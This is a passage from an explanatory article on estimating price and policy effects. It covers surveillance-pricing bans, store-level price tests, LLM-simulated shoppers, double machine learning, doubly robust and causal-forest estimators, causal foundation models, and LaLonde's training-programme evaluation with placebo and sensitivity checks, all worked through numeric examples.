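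In September, Seattle became the first US city to ban surveillance pricing, though only for large grocery retailers (Chain Store Age, *Seattle bans surveillance pricing*, 2026). In November, the New York City Council approved a ban that covers all types of retailer. *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026) describes fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Each affected customer or transaction counts separately, so an illegal test on 10,000 shoppers could cost $10 million. The law still allows transparent discounts, such as loyalty programmes. Maryland and Connecticut have also passed laws on surveillance pricing, and New York's governor has until 31 December to sign a state bill.

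Setting a price purely at random requires no personal data, so a ban on using such data does not obviously prohibit random tests. Choosing test groups from customers' accounts or purchase histories is legally riskier. Seattle also requires prices to be clearly posted and available to all shoppers, which is hard to reconcile with showing two people different prices for the same milk.

A seller can avoid most of these problems by randomising prices by store and week instead of by person, so that everyone in a store sees the same price. Suppose 40 stores take part for 10 weeks, the price is 10% higher in half of the 400 store-weeks, and a store sells 100 packs in an ordinary week, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 packs. With an elasticity of −2, sales fall by about 17 packs, which the test would easily detect. A test on individuals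 would be much better at showing how different kinds of customer respond. Customers also stock up when prices are low, so each price should stay in place for several weeks, which leaves fewer independent comparisons.

### Tests on simulated shoppers

Several companies now sell tests on simulated customers. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is given a description of a person, a product and a price, and answers in the role of that person. These tests are quick, and no real customer has to pay a higher price. They can still be confounded, even though the analyst sets the price. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that changing the price in the text also changed the model's assumptions about other conditions.

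In one study, researchers gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the regular price. When they asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to assume that the shopper had paid more last time, that the rival product cost more and that the product had longer until its expiry date. A shopper who sees a high price could sensibly assume the same, because expensive shops tend to be expensive throughout. The model was in effect estimating E[Y | Z = z], when the analyst wanted E[Y(z)]. As the price increased, the average simulated demand curve rose and then fell, whereas purchases fell steadily in a survey of 1,000 people about the same products.

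Spelling out the missing details caused other problems. When Gui and Toubia fixed the rival's price in a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers don't behave this way. Adding more detail about the shoppers' personalities and attitudes improved the answers at first, then made them worse.

Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range worked better. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and real purchase probabilities fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still far too large for setting prices. Training the model on people's survey answers about other groups of products reduced the gap to 0.11. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and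 Zhang (2026) repeated the pricing task with four models, including GPT-5, and found that describing the experiment was enough to align their answers with the survey.

More recent simulations look more realistic. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, had models choose products from images of shop shelves and obtained a price elasticity of −1.09. They compared this with measured values between −0.70, for items at Walmart, and −2.62, an average of published studies. Two of the three work for the company Intellicia. *TwinStore* (2026), which describes the simulated store used in that study, reports elasticities from −0.78 to −1.60, depending on the model and the set-up.

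A simulated elasticity that falls inside that range is not enough to choose a price. The shop that sells 100 packs at €10 and pays €6 for each makes €400. Raising the price by 10% would increase its profit to about €468 if the elasticity is −0.70 and to about €451 at the simulated −1.09, but would reduce it to about €390 at −2.62. The shop needs the elasticity of its own product, and the simulations have not been tested against randomised prices for individual products.

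Simulated tests of other marketing decisions have a mixed record against real experiments. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online retailer. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. Always guessing that the new version was better would have been right 57% of the time, and rerunning the real tests would have agreed with the originals only 69% of the time. The simulated effects were much too large until the researchers corrected them using customers' earlier behaviour. In a study of news headlines by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, the raw simulated answers instead underestimated the effect, recovering only 39% of the effect on real readers.

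Persson and colleagues call tests on simulated people "correct only by assumption", whereas randomisation makes a test on real people correct by design. They explain that real people's responses can correct a simulated test under two assumptions. First, the simulated answer and recorded characteristics must together capture everything through which the treatment affects people. Second, the relation between simulated and real answers must be the same in the new test as in the old data. These assumptions are hardest to defend for a new kind of product or a price nobody has charged, where a simulation would save the most money.

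The data used for the correction must also contain price changes that demand did not cause. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) adjusted simulated shoppers to past sales of 100 styles of trousers at H&M. This improved the sales forecasts, but if H&M had marked down trousers that were selling badly, the adjustment would have built the confounded link between price and demand into the simulation. The paper's pricing test could not detect this error because it evaluated the chosen prices with a demand model fitted in the same way.

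Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish simulating the wrong customers from simulating the right customers but getting their responses wrong. If a panel has too many young city dwellers, a company can give them less weight. If the model also exaggerates how much young city dwellers want the product, weighting won't help, and the company needs answers from real young city dwellers. In one case they cite, an older model overestimated about threefold how much people would pay for a projector built into a laptop, while a newer one came close to the human figure.

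A simulation can reasonably replace the early stages of a price test, such as finding confusing wording or cutting twenty possible offers to the three most worth trying. It can also make the real test more precise. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found substantial bias when simulated answers replaced real participants' answers, but using the same predictions to adjust real results is much safer. The analyst predicts each store's sales before the test, then compares how far actual sales differ from the predictions at each price. If the predictions explain half the variation in sales, the test becomes as precise as one with twice as many store-weeks. If they are useless, a regression will give them almost no weight, and the random prices still identify the effect.

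## Estimating the effect with machine learning

Even when the right confounders are recorded, an analyst still has to estimate the effect. Part of that work is ordinary forecasting, such as predicting how many rooms a hotel sells on a given kind of night and what it usually charges. Machine learning does this well, especially when the records include hundreds of characteristics. But no method in this section identifies an effect. If the records omit a confounder and nothing else moved the price, all of these methods can give precise estimates of the wrong number.

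### How a penalty tuned for forecasting biases the effect

The most direct approach is to put the price and all the recorded characteristics into one model and take the coefficient on price as its effect. With many characteristics, such a model tends to fit chance patterns, so analysts add a penalty for large coefficients. This shrinks coefficients towards zero, and some penalties, such as the lasso, remove some variables altogether. Analysts usually choose the penalty's strength by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best forecasts on held-out data.

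Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, note that leaving out a variable with a small true coefficient can improve a forecast. Suppose a hotel has records of 100 nights, half at €100 and half at €150. As before, nine in ten nights at €150 are busy and nine in ten at €100 are quiet. This time a busy night sells only 6 more rooms than a quiet one at the same price, and sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 rooms. Estimating the coefficient for busy nights adds about 20² / 100 = 4 to the average squared error of new forecasts. Leaving it out adds only 6² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.24, because price already predicts fairly well which nights are busy.

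A penalty tuned for forecasting will therefore tend to drop the kind of night, although it is a confounder. The price coefficient then picks up some of the effect of the kind of night and averages about −0.5 rooms per euro instead of the true −0.6. With a standard error of about 0.08, the 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 78% of the time. If the penalty drops several weak confounders that all raise both prices and sales, their biases add up.

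Shrinking a confounder's coefficient also causes bias, even if the confounder stays in the model. Statisticians call this regularisation bias. In the original hotel records, sales equal 110 − 0.6 × price, plus 50 rooms on busy nights. If a penalty shrinks the 50 to 40, the best-fitting price coefficient becomes −0.44, and the estimated loss from a €50 increase falls from 30 rooms to 22.

### Double machine learning on the hotel nights

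Double machine learning uses predictive models for the parts of the problem that are forecasts, and estimates the effect in a separate step:

1. Split the nights at random into, say, five groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, train one model on the other four folds to predict the price from the recorded characteristics. Train another to predict rooms sold from the same characteristics, without using the price.
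3. Subtract the predictions for each night from its actual price and sales. The differences are the remainders.
4. Regress the sales remainders on the price remainders over all the nights.

For the hotel, the only characteristic is whether the night is quiet or busy. The best predictions are an average price of €105 and 47 rooms sold on quiet nights, and €145 and 73 rooms on busy nights.

| Kind of night | Price | Nights | Rooms sold | Price remainder | Sales remainder |
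|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | €100 | 90 | 50 | −5 | +3 |
| Quiet | €150 | 10 | 20 | +45 | −27 |
| Busy | €100 | 10 | 100 | −45 | +27 |
| Busy | €150 | 90 | 70 | +5 | −3 |

The slope is the sum of the products of the two remainders, divided by the sum of the squared price remainders. This gives −27,000 / 45,000 = −0.6 rooms per euro, or −30 rooms for a €50 increase, which is the true effect. The 20 nights with an unusual price for their kind account for 90% of both sums, so the estimate depends mostly on a tenth of the records.

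If the records don't include the kind of night, both models can only predict the overall averages, €125 and 60 rooms. The price remainders are then −25 and +25, the sales remainders average −5 and +5, and the slope is +0.2. The analyst would wrongly conclude that raising the price fills rooms, even after following every step correctly.

Held-out folds matter because a flexible model can memorise the nights it learned from. If it reproduced each night's price exactly, every price remainder would be zero and there would be nothing to compare. Comparing remainders predates machine learning. *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 1933 paper by the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh, who used linear regression.

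### Why errors in the two predictions multiply

Let β be the true effect, V the part of the price that the recorded characteristics don't explain, a the error in the predicted price and b the error in the predicted sales. The price remainder is V − a, and the sales remainder is βV − b plus chance. When both predictions come from other folds, a and b are unrelated to V and to chance, so in large samples the slope is

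(β × average of V² + average of a × b) / (average of V² + average of a²).

If the price prediction is exact, the slope is β however poor the sales prediction is. Otherwise, the bias comes from the product of the two prediction errors and the square of the price error, so small errors cause very little bias.

The table compares this with the single model for the hotel, where the average of V² is 225. In the single model, the penalty shrinks the coefficient for busy nights by the percentage shown. In double machine learning, both models underestimate the difference between busy and quiet nights by that percentage.

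| Shrinkage | Effect from a single model | Effect from double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.44 | −0.52 |
| 10% | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| 5% | −0.56 | −0.59 |

Halving the shrinkage halves the single model's bias but cuts the bias of double machine learning to roughly a quarter. Double machine learning can therefore use models whose prediction errors shrink slowly as the data grows. With 10,000 cases, two prediction errors of around 1/10 multiply to 1/100, which is about the size of the chance error in the slope. In theory, confidence intervals are reliable if both prediction errors fall faster than one over the fourth root of the number of cases.

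Kumar, Boluki and colleagues (2022), who work for the pricing software company PROS, tested the method on simulated airline bookings in *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation*. The simulation covered two years of daily departures of a 100-seat flight, and the records included everything that influenced demand apart from chance. A single neural network that estimated baseline demand and price sensitivity together had an average error of 24.9% in price sensitivity. Predicting prices and bookings separately and relating the remainders gave an error of 4.2%. A variant that needed a third prediction, trained on another model's output, had an error of 17.4%, and it did about as badly as the single network when they gave more weight to groups with more bookings. How an analyst adapts the method to a particular kind of data can therefore matter as much as the choice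 to use it.

The two-step method also has the practical advantage that an analyst can check its predictions of prices and bookings against held-out data. The single network's estimate of baseline demand cannot be checked this way, because baseline demand is never observed. Kumar and colleagues add that better learners cannot correct for confounders missing from the records, and they recommend instruments or random prices for that problem.

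### Doubly robust estimators

Double machine learning in this form assumes that a €1 increase has the same effect everywhere. If the effect differs between kinds of night, the regression gives more weight to the kinds whose price varied most, and the result may not be the average effect over all nights. Doubly robust estimators avoid this problem. For a decision with a few options, the best-known version estimates the average outcome under option z as the average over all cases of

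m(z, X) + [1 if Z = z, otherwise 0] × (Y − m(z, X)) / e(z, X).

Here m(z, X) is the predicted outcome under option z, and e(z, X) is the predicted chance that a case with characteristics X received it. The second term corrects the outcome prediction using the cases that received z, with more weight on those that were unlikely to receive it.

Suppose the analyst's sales model ignores the kind of night and predicts 65 rooms at €150. The ten quiet nights at that price each sold 45 rooms fewer than predicted. Only one quiet night in ten had that price, so each counts ten times, for a total of −4,500. The 90 busy nights at that price each sold 5 rooms more than predicted and count 1/0.9 times, which adds 500. Averaged over all 200 nights, the correction is −4,000 / 200 = −20, which lowers the estimate from 65 to 45, the true average. The same calculation at €100 raises the estimate from 55 to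 75, so the estimated effect of charging €150 instead of €100 is 45 − 75 = −30 rooms.

| Sales prediction | Predicted chance of each price | Estimated effect of €150 rather than €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the kind of night | Uses the kind of night | −30 |
| Uses the kind of night | One half on every night | −30 |
| Ignores the kind of night | Uses the kind of night | −30 |
| Ignores the kind of night | One half on every night | +10 |

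The estimator is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either prediction is right. This helps when an analyst has hundreds of recorded characteristics and might model the confounders incorrectly in one of the predictions. If the records don't include the kind of night, neither prediction can account for it and the estimate is +10. The method also depends heavily on overlap. If only one quiet night in a hundred had been priced at €150, that night would count a hundred times, and an unusual wedding party could determine the estimate.

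### Causal forests and effects that vary

A causal forest, developed by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, estimates how an effect varies with recorded characteristics. Each of its trees repeatedly splits the cases into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible, whereas a tree in an ordinary random forest splits them into groups within which outcomes are similar.

Suppose that raising the price by €50 reduces sales by 15 rooms on a weekday and 45 on a weekend. A forest trained to forecast sales would probably split first on whether the night is busy, because busy nights sell 50 more rooms at the same price. A causal forest usually starts from the remainders, which no longer contain that difference. It would split weekdays from weekends, because sales fall by 0.3 rooms per euro on weekdays and 0.9 on weekends.

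To estimate the effect for a new night, the forest finds the group that the night falls into in each tree. A past night gets a large weight w if it often shares a group with the new one. The estimate is the slope between the remainders, with these weights:

effect = sum of (w × price remainder × sales remainder) / sum of (w × price remainder²).

When a tree chooses splits where the estimated effects differ, some of those differences are due to chance. Each tree therefore uses some nights to choose its splits and other nights to estimate the effects within each group.

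Even so, effects are harder to estimate than outcomes, and small groups make the problem worse. In a group of 50 similar nights on which sales have a standard deviation of 20 rooms, the standard error of average sales is about 2.8 rooms. The standard error of the higher price's effect is about 5.7 rooms if 25 nights had each price, and about 9.4 if 45 nights had one price and 5 the other, which is roughly the split within each kind of night at the hotel.

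Noise also makes effects look more varied than they are. If a forest produced 20 such groups, each with 25 nights at each price, and the true effect was −30 rooms in all of them, the largest and smallest estimates would differ by about 21 rooms on average. A manager who gave discounts to the groups that seemed most responsive would be choosing them partly because of noise.

### Recent estimates of demand

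Older demand models could make little use of a product's photograph and description, which contain much of what shoppers respond to. Bach and colleagues used neural networks to turn the text and images for 9,613 toy cars on Amazon into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar products. They measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, and estimate that multiplying the effect of price on the rank by about two gives an approximate price elasticity.

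The embeddings improved the forecasts. On held-out data, decision trees using ordinary product information explained 46% of the variation in the sales measure and 20% in price, while a neural network that also used text and images explained 62% and 65%. Yet when Bach and colleagues regressed sales on price with the embeddings among the controls, the estimated effect on the rank measure was between 0 and −0.2, which is implausibly small.

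Adding each product's sales and price from the previous four-week period moved the estimates to around −0.5, with 90% confidence intervals from about −0.6 to −0.45, which correspond to an elasticity between −1.2 and −0.9. Past sales reflect how visible and well liked a product is, which influences both its price and its current sales. Once the model included past sales and prices, adding embeddings changed the average effect by less than 0.03. The embeddings had improved the forecasts but had not captured the main confounder.

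Product characteristics seem to matter more for explaining how price sensitivity differs between products. The estimated elasticities ranged from about −2.8 to almost zero, and demand for more expensive and better-selling toys was more sensitive to price. The evidence that the embeddings themselves explain these differences is weaker, with p-values of 0.03 in two versions of the model and 0.08 in the most flexible one. The paper gives an average elasticity of about −2.1 for this analysis, but its table of estimates implies about −1.3. All of these results assume that sellers do not adjust prices to changes in demand within the same period. Bach and colleagues think such adjustments are probably small, since many prices stay the same for weeks, but they could not find a credible instrument to test this.

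Zhang, Nurbavliyev and colleagues, in *A Debiased Machine Learning Framework for Optimizing Price Promotion within E-commerce*, compared each product with itself at other times. They work for Beyond, an online furniture retailer. From each product's daily sales and discount they subtracted that product's own averages, then trained a model on the differences. This resembles double machine learning with the product's average as the prediction. A regression shows how much the comparison matters:

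| Discount | Extra daily sales per product, comparing across products | Extra daily sales per product, comparing within products |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.449 | 0.206 |
| 10% | 0.345 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 0.367 | 0.307 |
| 20% | 0.221 | 0.369 |
| 25% | 0.121 | 0.382 |

Across products, a 5% discount appears to sell almost four times as many extra items as a 25% discount, probably because the retailer tended to give 5% discounts to popular products. Within products, deeper discounts sell more. The main model's forecasts also improved, explaining 70% of the variation in held-out sales instead of 62%, so a better effect estimate does not always make forecasts less accurate.

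The retailer then ran a two-week trial in which it randomly assigned about 3 million products to discounts chosen by the old system or the new one, with the same total discount budget. The new system's products earned 3% more revenue and 2% more profit. This is unusually direct evidence that a change in the model made money, but the new system also used a different learning algorithm, so the trial does not isolate the effect of comparing products with themselves. If a discounted sofa in one group took sales from a similar sofa in the other, the gain for the whole shop would be smaller than these figures. The method removes only confounders that stay the same over time, so if staff deepen a product's discount when its sales start to slip, the estimated effect of discounts will be too small.

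An instrument avoids some of these problems, but the choice of learner can still change the answer. Yang and Kimoto (2026), in *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables*, studied Cheerios, Rice Krispies and Grape-Nuts in 86 supermarkets over 4,363 store-weeks. They predicted the cereals' relative prices from promotions and what the chain had paid for its stock. They then included the unpredicted part of the price in the demand model, as a stand-in for unrecorded influences on demand. They repeated the analysis with five learners for the prediction step. A negative coefficient means a cereal loses share when its relative price rises.

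| Learner for the prediction step | Price coefficient | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.806 | 0.297 | −1.39 to −0.22 |
| Lasso | −0.682 | 0.333 | −1.33 to −0.03 |
| Local quadratic regression | −0.622 | 0.350 | −1.31 to 0.06 |
| Boosted trees | −0.515 | 0.304 | −1.11 to 0.08 |
| Penalised splines | 0.096 | 0.386 | −0.66 to 0.85 |

The intervals all overlap, and only two of them exclude zero. Some of the spread may therefore be due to noise, although all five estimates use the same store-weeks and tuned learners. An analyst who had tried only one learner could have reported a clear response to price or none, depending on the learner. Reporting estimates from several learners, chosen in advance, shows this uncertainty. But all five would be biased if the chain's costs were related to unrecorded demand. This is possible because the recorded cost is an average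 over the stock on hand, which depends partly on earlier sales and restocking.

### Causal foundation models

Analysts normally build a new model for each causal question. Causal foundation models, which appeared in 2025, are neural networks trained once that can then be applied to new datasets. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes the method, which trains the network on simulated data. A program draws a random causal system, including which variables influence which, and generates the records an analyst would see, with one decision and one outcome per case. The network receives these records and a question about an effect, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the true answer, which is known from the simulation. After training on a great many simulated datasets, the developers fix the network's weights. A user then supplies real records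 as examples and gets an estimate almost immediately.

When the choice is whether to treat, Do-PFN estimates the whole range of outcomes that each option would cause, CausalPFN estimates the average outcome of each, and CausalFM estimates the difference between the two. CausalFM also covers some cases with instruments. *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (2026) introduced CCPFN, which estimates a full curve of outcomes for decisions such as a price. Stith and colleagues report that these models match or beat leading methods that need training on each dataset. In the simulated market for tissues, however, CCPFN did no better than ordinary forecasting models.

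The networks learn to answer causal questions from simulated data, so they inherit the assumptions of the simulations. CCPFN, for example, in effect assumes unconfoundedness, because its simulated records include every confounder. If an analyst gave such a model the hotel's prices and sales but not the kind of night, the answer most consistent with its training would be that raising the price sells 10 more rooms, and data from more nights would make the model more confident in that wrong answer.

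Developers could add hidden confounders to the simulations, but the answer would then depend on how often the simulations included them. Suppose only two simulated hotels could have produced the records. In one, nothing is hidden and the price increase gains 10 rooms. In the other, the kind of night is hidden and the increase loses 30. If the simulations included both hotels equally often, the best possible model would give each answer a 50% chance and estimate an average effect of −10 rooms. This would show the uncertainty, but the 50% would come from how often the developers simulated each hotel. Records from a thousand more such nights would leave it unchanged, because both hotels would be equally likely to produce them.

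*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) argues that existing models cannot distinguish real effects from confounded associations or flag effects that the data do not identify. It proposes a model for data that follow the same cases over time, which learns to indicate how reliable its estimates are. A signal learned from simulations can help to detect problems that are visible in the records, such as poor overlap, but it cannot tell the two hotels apart because their records are the same.

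## Evaluating a past policy and checking the answer

A government that has run a training course usually wants to know how much more the participants earned because of it, which is called the effect on the treated. An analyst can estimate this using records of people who did not take the course, but normally has no way to know whether the estimate is right. If the course was run as a randomised experiment, researchers can check by setting aside the control group, estimating the effect from other records, and comparing that estimate with the experiment's result.

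### LaLonde's test

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered jobs to Americans with very poor prospects, who were women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The organisers randomly assigned applicants either to a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, in a small crew with a counsellor, or to a control group that got no help. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compared 297 men who got these jobs with 425 who did not. In 1978, after the programme, the participants earned an average of $5,976 and the control group $5,090. The programme therefore raised men's earnings by $886 a year (in 1982 dollars), with a standard error of $476, and women's by $851.

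LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). In 1975, before the programme, the male participants earned about $3,000 on average, compared with about $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men. LaLonde therefore also tried smaller groups, such as CPS men who were poor and out of work. The table shows some of the estimated effects on men's earnings.

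| Method | Experimental controls | All PSID men | All CPS men | Poor, jobless CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | −$1,300 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | $224 |
| Difference-in-differences, 1975 to 1978 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 | −$1,637 |
| Adjusted for all recorded characteristics | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 | $1,466 |

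The estimates barely change with the method when the comparison group is the experimental controls. With the survey groups, they range from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. Some difference-in-differences estimates are close to the experimental result, but LaLonde argued that a careful economist would have rejected them. The participants were younger than the survey men, so their earnings would have grown faster anyway. Many had also joined after a year of low earnings and would have recovered without the program. Adjusting for age alone changed the PSID estimate from $425 to −$749.

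The choice of comparison group would have decided whether the programme continued. It cost about $6,800 per male participant, and a lasting gain of $886 a year would repay that in under eight years. A loss of $1,228 a year would have been a reason to close it. LaLonde warned policymakers that evaluations without experiments "may contain large and unknown biases resulting from specification errors".

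### Checking overlap and trimming

Methods have improved since 1986, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) repeats the test with modern ones. It mainly uses a subset of the men that Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba assembled in 1999, for whom the data include earnings in both 1974 and 1975. The subset contains 185 participants and 260 experimental controls, and the experimental effect is $1,794, with a standard error of $671. The groups that replace the experimental controls are 15,992 men from the CPS and 2,490 from the PSID.

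The first check is for overlap. With ten recorded characteristics, there are too many kinds of men to count the cases of each, so Imbens and Xu used the propensity score, which is the chance that a person with given characteristics is a participant. An analyst can repeat the check as follows:

1. Put participants and survey men in one dataset, with a column that marks the participants.
2. Train a model to predict that column from characteristics measured before the programme. Imbens and Xu used a type of random forest.
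3. Convert each predicted chance e to log odds, log(e / (1 − e)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. Log odds of −3 mean a chance of about 5%, and log odds of 3 mean about 95%.
4. Draw a histogram for each group and look for participants whose scores few or no survey men share.

In the experiment, the histograms of scores for participants and controls were almost the same. When the comparison men came from either survey instead, many participants had scores that none of those men had, and many of the men had scores too low to be useful for comparison.

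The remedy is trimming. At a score of 0.9, there is only one survey man for every nine participants, so Imbens and Xu removed men with scores above 0.9 in the CPS comparison and above 0.8 in the PSID one. They then estimated the scores again and paired each remaining participant with a survey man who had a similar score. This left 164 pairs with the CPS and 80 with the PSID. (For the removal step, the score was the chance of being in the experiment at all, so that they could remove the same kinds of men from the experimental controls and still have a true effect to compare with. An analyst without an experiment has to use the participants alone.)

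Discarding nearly all the survey men, going from 15,992 to 185, raises the standard error of a difference in averages by only about 40%. That standard error is proportional to √(1/participants + 1/comparison men), and the small number of participants was already the main source of noise. A bigger problem is that trimming changes which participants the estimate describes. Among the 80 participants who remained in the PSID comparison, the experimental effect was $306, compared with $1,794 for all participants.

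### What the modern methods recovered

Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to each sample. The table shows the plain difference and the results of five of the methods, with the full and trimmed samples side by side.

| Method | CPS, full | CPS, trimmed | PSID, full | PSID, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | $1,794 | $1,911 | $1,794 | $306 |
| Plain difference | −$8,498 | $1,484 | −$15,205 | −$1,505 |
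| Regression | $1,066 | $1,751 | $4 | −$1,940 |
| Matching on characteristics | $1,729 | $2,138 | $2,255 | −$1,565 |
| Weighting by propensity score | $1,224 | $1,398 | $665 | −$2,038 |
| Double machine learning | $1,023 | $1,803 | $45 | −$1,806 |
| Doubly robust, with forests | $1,550 | $1,440 | $1,512 | −$1,957 |

With the CPS men, every method except the plain difference estimated a gain, and after trimming even the plain difference was close to the truth. With the PSID men, the methods all estimated a loss of roughly $1,400 to $2,500 after trimming, although the experiment showed a small gain. The standard errors of the PSID estimates are around $1,200, so chance could explain much of the gap.

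The problem is clearer in the original, larger sample of men, which has no data on 1974 earnings. With CPS men as the comparison group, after trimming, all ten methods estimated a loss of between about $300 and $600, while the experiment showed a gain of $802. Agreement between methods shows that they estimate the same adjusted difference between participants and survey men, which equals the effect only if unconfoundedness holds.

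Estimates for particular kinds of men were less reliable than the averages. In the experiment, the estimated effects for different participants ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full CPS group they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of participants appeared to lose from the programme. An official who used those estimates to screen applicants would have turned away many men whom the programme helped. Trimming narrowed the range to −$2,877 to $5,758, still wider than in the experiment.

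### Placebo tests on earlier earnings

A placebo test estimates an effect that must be zero. The programme could not have changed what men earned before it began, so an apparent effect on earlier earnings is a sign that the groups differ in some way the adjustment has missed. To run the test on the training data:

1. Use 1975 earnings as the outcome in place of 1978 earnings.
2. Remove 1975 earnings and 1975 employment from the characteristics used for adjustment, and keep 1974 earnings.
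3. Trim again without the removed characteristics.
4. Run the same methods and compare the estimates with zero, taking account of their standard errors.

| Method | CPS, full | CPS, trimmed | PSID, full | PSID, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | $265 | $274 | $265 | −$210 |
| Regression | −$1,135 | −$1,257 | −$2,757 | −$3,695 |
| Matching on characteristics | −$1,466 | −$1,411 | −$1,914 | −$3,790 |
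| Double machine learning | −$1,106 | −$1,264 | −$2,484 | −$3,456 |
| Doubly robust, with forests | −$1,265 | −$1,415 | −$2,345 | −$3,675 |

The experimental figures are within one standard error of zero. All the others are far below zero, even for the CPS men, for whom the experiment suggests the main estimates were about right. Imbens and Xu offer two possible explanations. Many participants may have lost a job in 1975, in which case 1975 earnings are a confounder, and the main estimates, which adjust for them, could be correct. Or the participants may have differed in something unrecorded, such as perseverance, that still affected their earnings in 1978. The test cannot distinguish the two, so an analyst without an experiment would have had no good reason to trust the main estimate for the CPS men.

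A study of lottery players in Massachusetts did pass a placebo test. It compared people who had won large prizes, paid in yearly instalments, with season-ticket holders who had won a small one-off sum. After winning, people with instalments below $100,000 a year earned $5,410 a year less from work than the comparison group. But they had also earned $4,580 a year less before winning, so the prize did not cause most of the gap. When Imbens and Xu adjusted for the number of tickets bought, earnings four to six years before the win and other characteristics, the doubly robust estimate of the prize's effect was a fall of $2,490. The same method gave a placebo effect of only $180, with a standard error of $540. The result is more believable because a lottery largely determined who won the large prizes and because the data covered six earlier years of earnings.

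A comparison group can pass a test on past earnings and still give the wrong estimate, because the test can't detect a difference that appears only later. One of LaLonde's comparison groups consisted of 118 surveyed women who were on welfare in 1975 and out of work in the spring of 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the participants'. The estimates were around $3,000 whichever method LaLonde used, but the true effect was $851. Between 1975 and 1979, the earnings of the women in the experimental control group grew by $2,942 without any help from the programme, while those of the surveyed women grew by $665. The controls had all applied for a job programme, so they were probably more ready to work.

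### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how far a hidden confounder could move the estimate. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a version for regression that describes the confounder by two numbers. R²(D) is the share it explains of the variation in participation that the recorded characteristics leave unexplained. R²(Y) is the share it explains of the remaining variation in earnings. The largest bias it could cause is

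standard error × √(degrees of freedom) × √( R²(Y) × R²(D) / (1 − R²(D)) ).

The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of people minus the number of variables in the regression. Suppose a study with 400 degrees of freedom estimates a gain of $1,800 with a standard error of $800. A hidden confounder that explained 5% of each kind of variation could account for about $820 of the gain (800 × 20 × √(0.05 × 0.05 / 0.95)). One that explained 11% of each could account for all of it.

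Whether 11% is a lot depends on the setting, so analysts compare the hidden confounder with a recorded characteristic. They calculate how much that characteristic explains beyond the others, then ask how the estimate would change if an equally strong confounder were missing. Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings for this comparison. The table gives the estimated effect for the men in the smaller sample and for the women, whose data other researchers have since reconstructed. These estimates differ from the earlier ones because they come from regressions on samples trimmed by a simpler rule, which kept people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

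| Strength of the hidden confounder | Men, CPS | Men, PSID | Women, PSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,900 | $2,600 | $630 |
| As strong as 1975 earnings | $1,807 | −$194 | $228 |
| Twice as strong | $1,748 | −$3,127 | −$202 |
| Three times as strong | $1,689 | −$4,678 | −$660 |

A hidden confounder three times as strong as 1975 earnings would not overturn the CPS estimate, but one as strong as 1975 earnings would overturn the PSID estimate for men. An official should therefore give the PSID estimate much less weight. The CPS result is reassuring only if 1975 earnings are a reasonable benchmark, because nothing in the records limits how strong a hidden confounder can be. The data are public, and *Tutorial for ‘LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades’*, by Imbens and Xu, provides R code for repeating the analysis.

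### Thousands of characteristics at Facebook

The training data contain only ten characteristics per person. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tested whether better records would solve the problem, using 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook and more than 5,000 features describing the users and experiments.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group that could see the ad and a control group that could not. The difference between the groups gives the true effect, which advertisers express as lift. If 1.06% of the people who saw an ad bought the product and 1.00% of them would have bought it anyway, the lift is 6%.

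The researchers then ignored the control group, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to, and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. The rest had not visited Facebook at the right time, or another advertiser had won the auction for the space on their screen. People who saw the ad therefore tended to be more active online, and Facebook's software had often judged them more likely to buy.

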